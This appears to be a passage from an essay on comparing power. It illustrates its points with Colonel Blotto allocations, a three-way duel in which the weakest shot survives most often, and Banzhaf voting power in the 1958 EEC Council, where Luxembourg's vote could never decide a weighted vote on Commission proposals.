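A ranking can fail even if there is only one kind of resource and we can count it perfectly. Suppose three armies have 15 identical units each, and each commander has divided these units among three battlefields. When two armies meet, the army with more units on a battlefield takes it, and the army that takes more battlefields wins.

| Army | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Total |
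|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Blue | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Green | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

Red beats Blue on fields 2 and 3. Blue beats Green on fields 1 and 2. Green beats Red on fields 1 and 3. We cannot score the armies so that the one with the higher score always wins. Red would have to score higher than Blue, and Blue higher than Green, which would put Red above Green even though Green beats Red.

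Tarsney's veto and boost raised a different problem, because we could not say which of the two powers was greater. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order, and it can still be useful for the pairs it does rank. With the three armies, we know who would win in every pair, but we still cannot put them in order.

A larger army can still lose. Suppose White places 25 units across three fields as (20, 3, 2), and Red places 15 as (2, 7, 6). White takes field 1 but loses the other two. It needed only three units to take field 1, so it wasted the other 17. Even an army of seven could beat White's placement with (0, 4, 3).

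Game theorists study this kind of problem as the Colonel Blotto game. According to *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (2012), Émile Borel proposed it in 1921, and Gross and Wagner named it in 1950. In the simplest version, which *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (2014) describes, two generals divide their forces among three equally valuable battlefields at the same time, so neither can see the other's choice. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) treats voting districts as the battlefields and advertising money as the troops. A party with the larger budget could lose an election by spending most of it in one district.

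With 15 units each, no placement is safe against an opponent who knows it. The opponent can abandon the field where you have the most units and put one more than you have on each of the others. Your strongest field must have at least five units, which leaves at most ten on the other two, so the opponent needs at most 12 to take both. Each general should therefore be unpredictable. If both choose as well as possible, they are in equilibrium and have equal chances, but they may not reach that equilibrium by trial and error. *The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game* (2022) reports that, in games of this family, players who keep switching to the best reply to each other tend to move away from equilibrium, and it links this to the circular pattern of wins.

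Size does matter, however. If White placed its 25 units as (9, 8, 8), an opponent would need at least 18 to take two fields, so no army of 15 could beat it. Under these rules, an army of 25 can therefore guarantee victory over any army of 15, while no army of 15 can guarantee victory over another of the same size. Both claims are about the best use of an army, so we can't predict from the number of units alone what will happen if the general uses them badly.

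The circle also depends on the fields being equally valuable. If field 1 contained the capital and was worth more than the other two together, the army with the most units there would always win, and the order would be White, Blue, Green, Red. Some real wars are like this, and a realist could say that many are. But the North Vietnamese improved their position by avoiding the large battles that American forces were best at, which is like leaving field 1 to White.

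### When the best shot is the first target

Comparing agents two at a time can also mislead when a third is present. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charles fight a three-way duel, and each wants to be the only survivor. They take turns firing in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until one is left. Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob two-thirds of the time, and Charles never misses. Flitney and Abbott work out this case in *Quantum two and three person duels* before considering a quantum version.

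Bob and Charles will aim at each other, because each would rather face Alice afterwards. Alice's best choice is to fire in the air and wait for one of them to die, because she will then have the first shot at the other. If she kills Bob now, Charles will kill her. If she kills Charles, Bob will fire next and she will be his only target.

After she has done so, Bob fires at Charles and kills him with probability 2/3. Alice then faces Bob and fires first. Let d be her chance of winning from there. She wins immediately with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 they both miss and start again. So d = 1/3 + (2/9)d, which gives d = 3/7. If Bob misses Charles, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles before he kills her too. Their chances of survival are:

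Alice: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

Bob: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63

Charles: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63

Alice, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, and Charles, the perfect shot, is the least likely. If Alice aimed at Charles in the first round instead of firing in the air, her chance of surviving would fall from 25/63, or about 40 per cent, to 59/189, or about 31 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the rules. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, also study a version in which a randomly chosen survivor fires next. The last two rows of the table apply their analysis to the same three people.

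| Rules | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice fires first, then Bob, then Charles | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| The same, but Alice has to aim at somebody | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| Charles fires first | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Random order, everyone aims at the best remaining opponent | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Random order, everyone picks a target at random | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

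When people pick their targets at random, each person's chance of survival is proportional to their accuracy, so Charles's skill helps him. He loses much of this advantage when the others see that he is the most dangerous and respond to it, and he loses the rest if he also has to fire last.

Even when the firing order is random, the best shot is not always the most likely to survive. Amengual and Toral find that if the three hit rates are 100, 80 and 50 per cent, the best shot survives 29 per cent of the time and the worst 36 per cent. They also imagine a league with many players of every level of skill, in which every group of three fights a non-lethal version of the contest. With a random order, the perfect shots win most often. If the worst of the three always fires first and the best last, players who hit about 55 per cent of the time are the most successful.

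Adding more duellists makes the most accurate one worse off, because everyone else aims at them. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the first to be eliminated were mostly the more accurate ones. For a similar reason, states sometimes combine against the strongest among them, which scholars of international relations call balancing. The duellists do not need an alliance, since each has a separate reason to choose the same target.

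Flitney and Abbott point out that if all three duellists are perfect shots, nobody wants to fire first, because whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other, so all three could survive indefinitely. Kitchen observes that nuclear-armed states have not used significant military force against one another, even in serious disputes. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear state mainly fears retaliation from the country it attacks, while a duellist fears the remaining opponent. But in both cases, being able to destroy any opponent does not by itself make doing so worthwhile.

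Ranking the three by accuracy still predicts some outcomes correctly. Charles would win a duel with Alice two times out of three even if she fired first. But he would win only one time in three against Bob if Bob fired first. So to say who would win, we have to specify who else is present and who moves first.

### A vote that never counted

The members of a voting body seem easier to rank, because the rules give each one a definite number of votes. In 1958 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Many decisions required 12 of the 17 votes.

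Luxembourg had a quarter as many votes as Germany with about one two-hundredth of the population, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) point out in *Voting in the European Union*, but its vote could never decide the result. It could do so only if the members in favour had exactly 11 votes without it, which was impossible because all the other members had an even number of votes. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) lists the smallest groups that could pass a proposal, and none includes Luxembourg. One consists of the three large countries, and the others consist of any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands.

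The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often a member's vote decides the result. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had the idea in 1946 while thinking about the United Nations, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. For each of the six members, we list the 2⁵ = 32 ways the other five could vote and count those in which the proposal would pass if the member voted yes and fail if it voted no.

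Belgium's two votes are decisive when the other members in favour have 10 or 11 votes. This happens when the Netherlands and exactly two of the large countries vote yes, whatever Luxembourg does. There are three ways to choose the two large countries and two ways for Luxembourg to vote, so Belgium is decisive in six of the 32 combinations of the other members' votes. Germany's four votes are decisive when the others in favour have between 8 and 11, which happens in ten combinations. The counts for all six members add up to 42, and a member's index is its share of that total.

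| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Combinations it decides, out of 32 | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

If every member were equally likely to vote yes or no, Luxembourg would still be on the winning side half the time. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give the general formula for a member's chance of being on the winning side as 1/2 plus half its chance of being decisive. Germany would be on the winning side 21 times out of 32, or about 66 per cent. In Barry's terms, all of Luxembourg's success would be luck, while part of Germany's would come from being decisive.

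A member's power can also rise when its share of the votes falls. Under the rules in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, Luxembourg had two of 58 votes after Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, down from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent of the total. But a proposal now needed 41 votes, and the four largest members had 40 between them. Luxembourg could make up the difference, so its vote had some power for the first time under weighted voting. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, expect the same paradox if the Western Balkan countries join the present Union. The members with the smallest populations would gain voting power even though more members would share it.

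The well-known story about 1958 leaves out some of the rules. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that Luxembourg's vote was powerless only in weighted Council votes on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also required at least four members to agree. The three large countries had enough votes but needed a fourth member, which could be Luxembourg, so its vote was decisive in one combination out of 32.

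The Banzhaf index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allied countries often vote together. The Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) had close economic ties and often took common positions. Suppose they had agreed to vote as a bloc and to decide its position by majority. Luxembourg would decide the bloc's position whenever Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed, which is half the time. The bloc would decide the Council's vote whenever exactly two of the three large countries were in favour, which is three times in eight. Luxembourg's chance of being decisive would therefore be 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. Belgium's chance would also be 3/16, the same as it was without the bloc.

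Luxembourg could influence the Council without voting. When France boycotted the Council's meetings in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the members negotiating. He chaired their meetings in 1966 and proposed a compromise that gave each country an informal veto over matters affecting its vital interests. The Banzhaf index rightly excludes this kind of influence because it measures the power that comes from the voting rule.

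Voting power can be measured in more than one way. To calculate the Shapley–Shubik index, we imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Some theorists treat the Banzhaf index as measuring influence over the decision, and the Shapley–Shubik index as measuring a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. The two usually give similar results, but Kovács and colleagues found a rare case in the European Union where they rank members differently. We can still say that Belgium's vote was more powerful than Luxembourg's on a Commission proposal in 1958, because Belgium could decide the outcome for some combinations of the other members' votes, while Luxembourg could not for any.

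### Comparing two agents at a time

We can usually make a sound comparison if we name two agents, the outcome each is trying to bring about, and the opposition each faces. "Charles is more powerful than Alice" could mean several things, but we can work out whether Charles would survive a duel with Alice two times out of three if she fired first.

Two agents being compared may oppose each other, as in a duel, or face the same opponent separately. Suppose two navies could each try to keep the same strait open to merchant ships. Against a blockade by warships, the first would succeed with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. Against mines and drones, the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.6. The first navy is therefore more powerful against warships, and the second against mines and drones. Averaging each navy's probabilities is necessary only if somebody has to choose one navy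 without knowing which threat it will face, in which case the weights are the likelihoods of the threats.

Once we name the opposition, we also know how much resistance to assume, which the definition of capability left open. We may have to specify what the opponents know too. The army placed as (20, 3, 2) is in much more danger from an opponent whose spies have seen its positions than from one who has to guess them.

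We can then make more general claims. If one navy did better against both kinds of threat, we could say it was better at keeping the strait open against either. If it also did better in every other strait we considered, we could drop the name of the strait. Someone who says that the United States is militarily more powerful than Luxembourg is summarising a long list of such comparisons. Nearly all of them favour the United States, so nobody needs to go through them.

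A ranking of power is reliable only for the kind of outcome it covers. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which established the European Economic Community, required unanimity for some Council decisions, so Luxembourg could block any of these with its one vote. The United States had no vote and would have had to persuade a member to block one.
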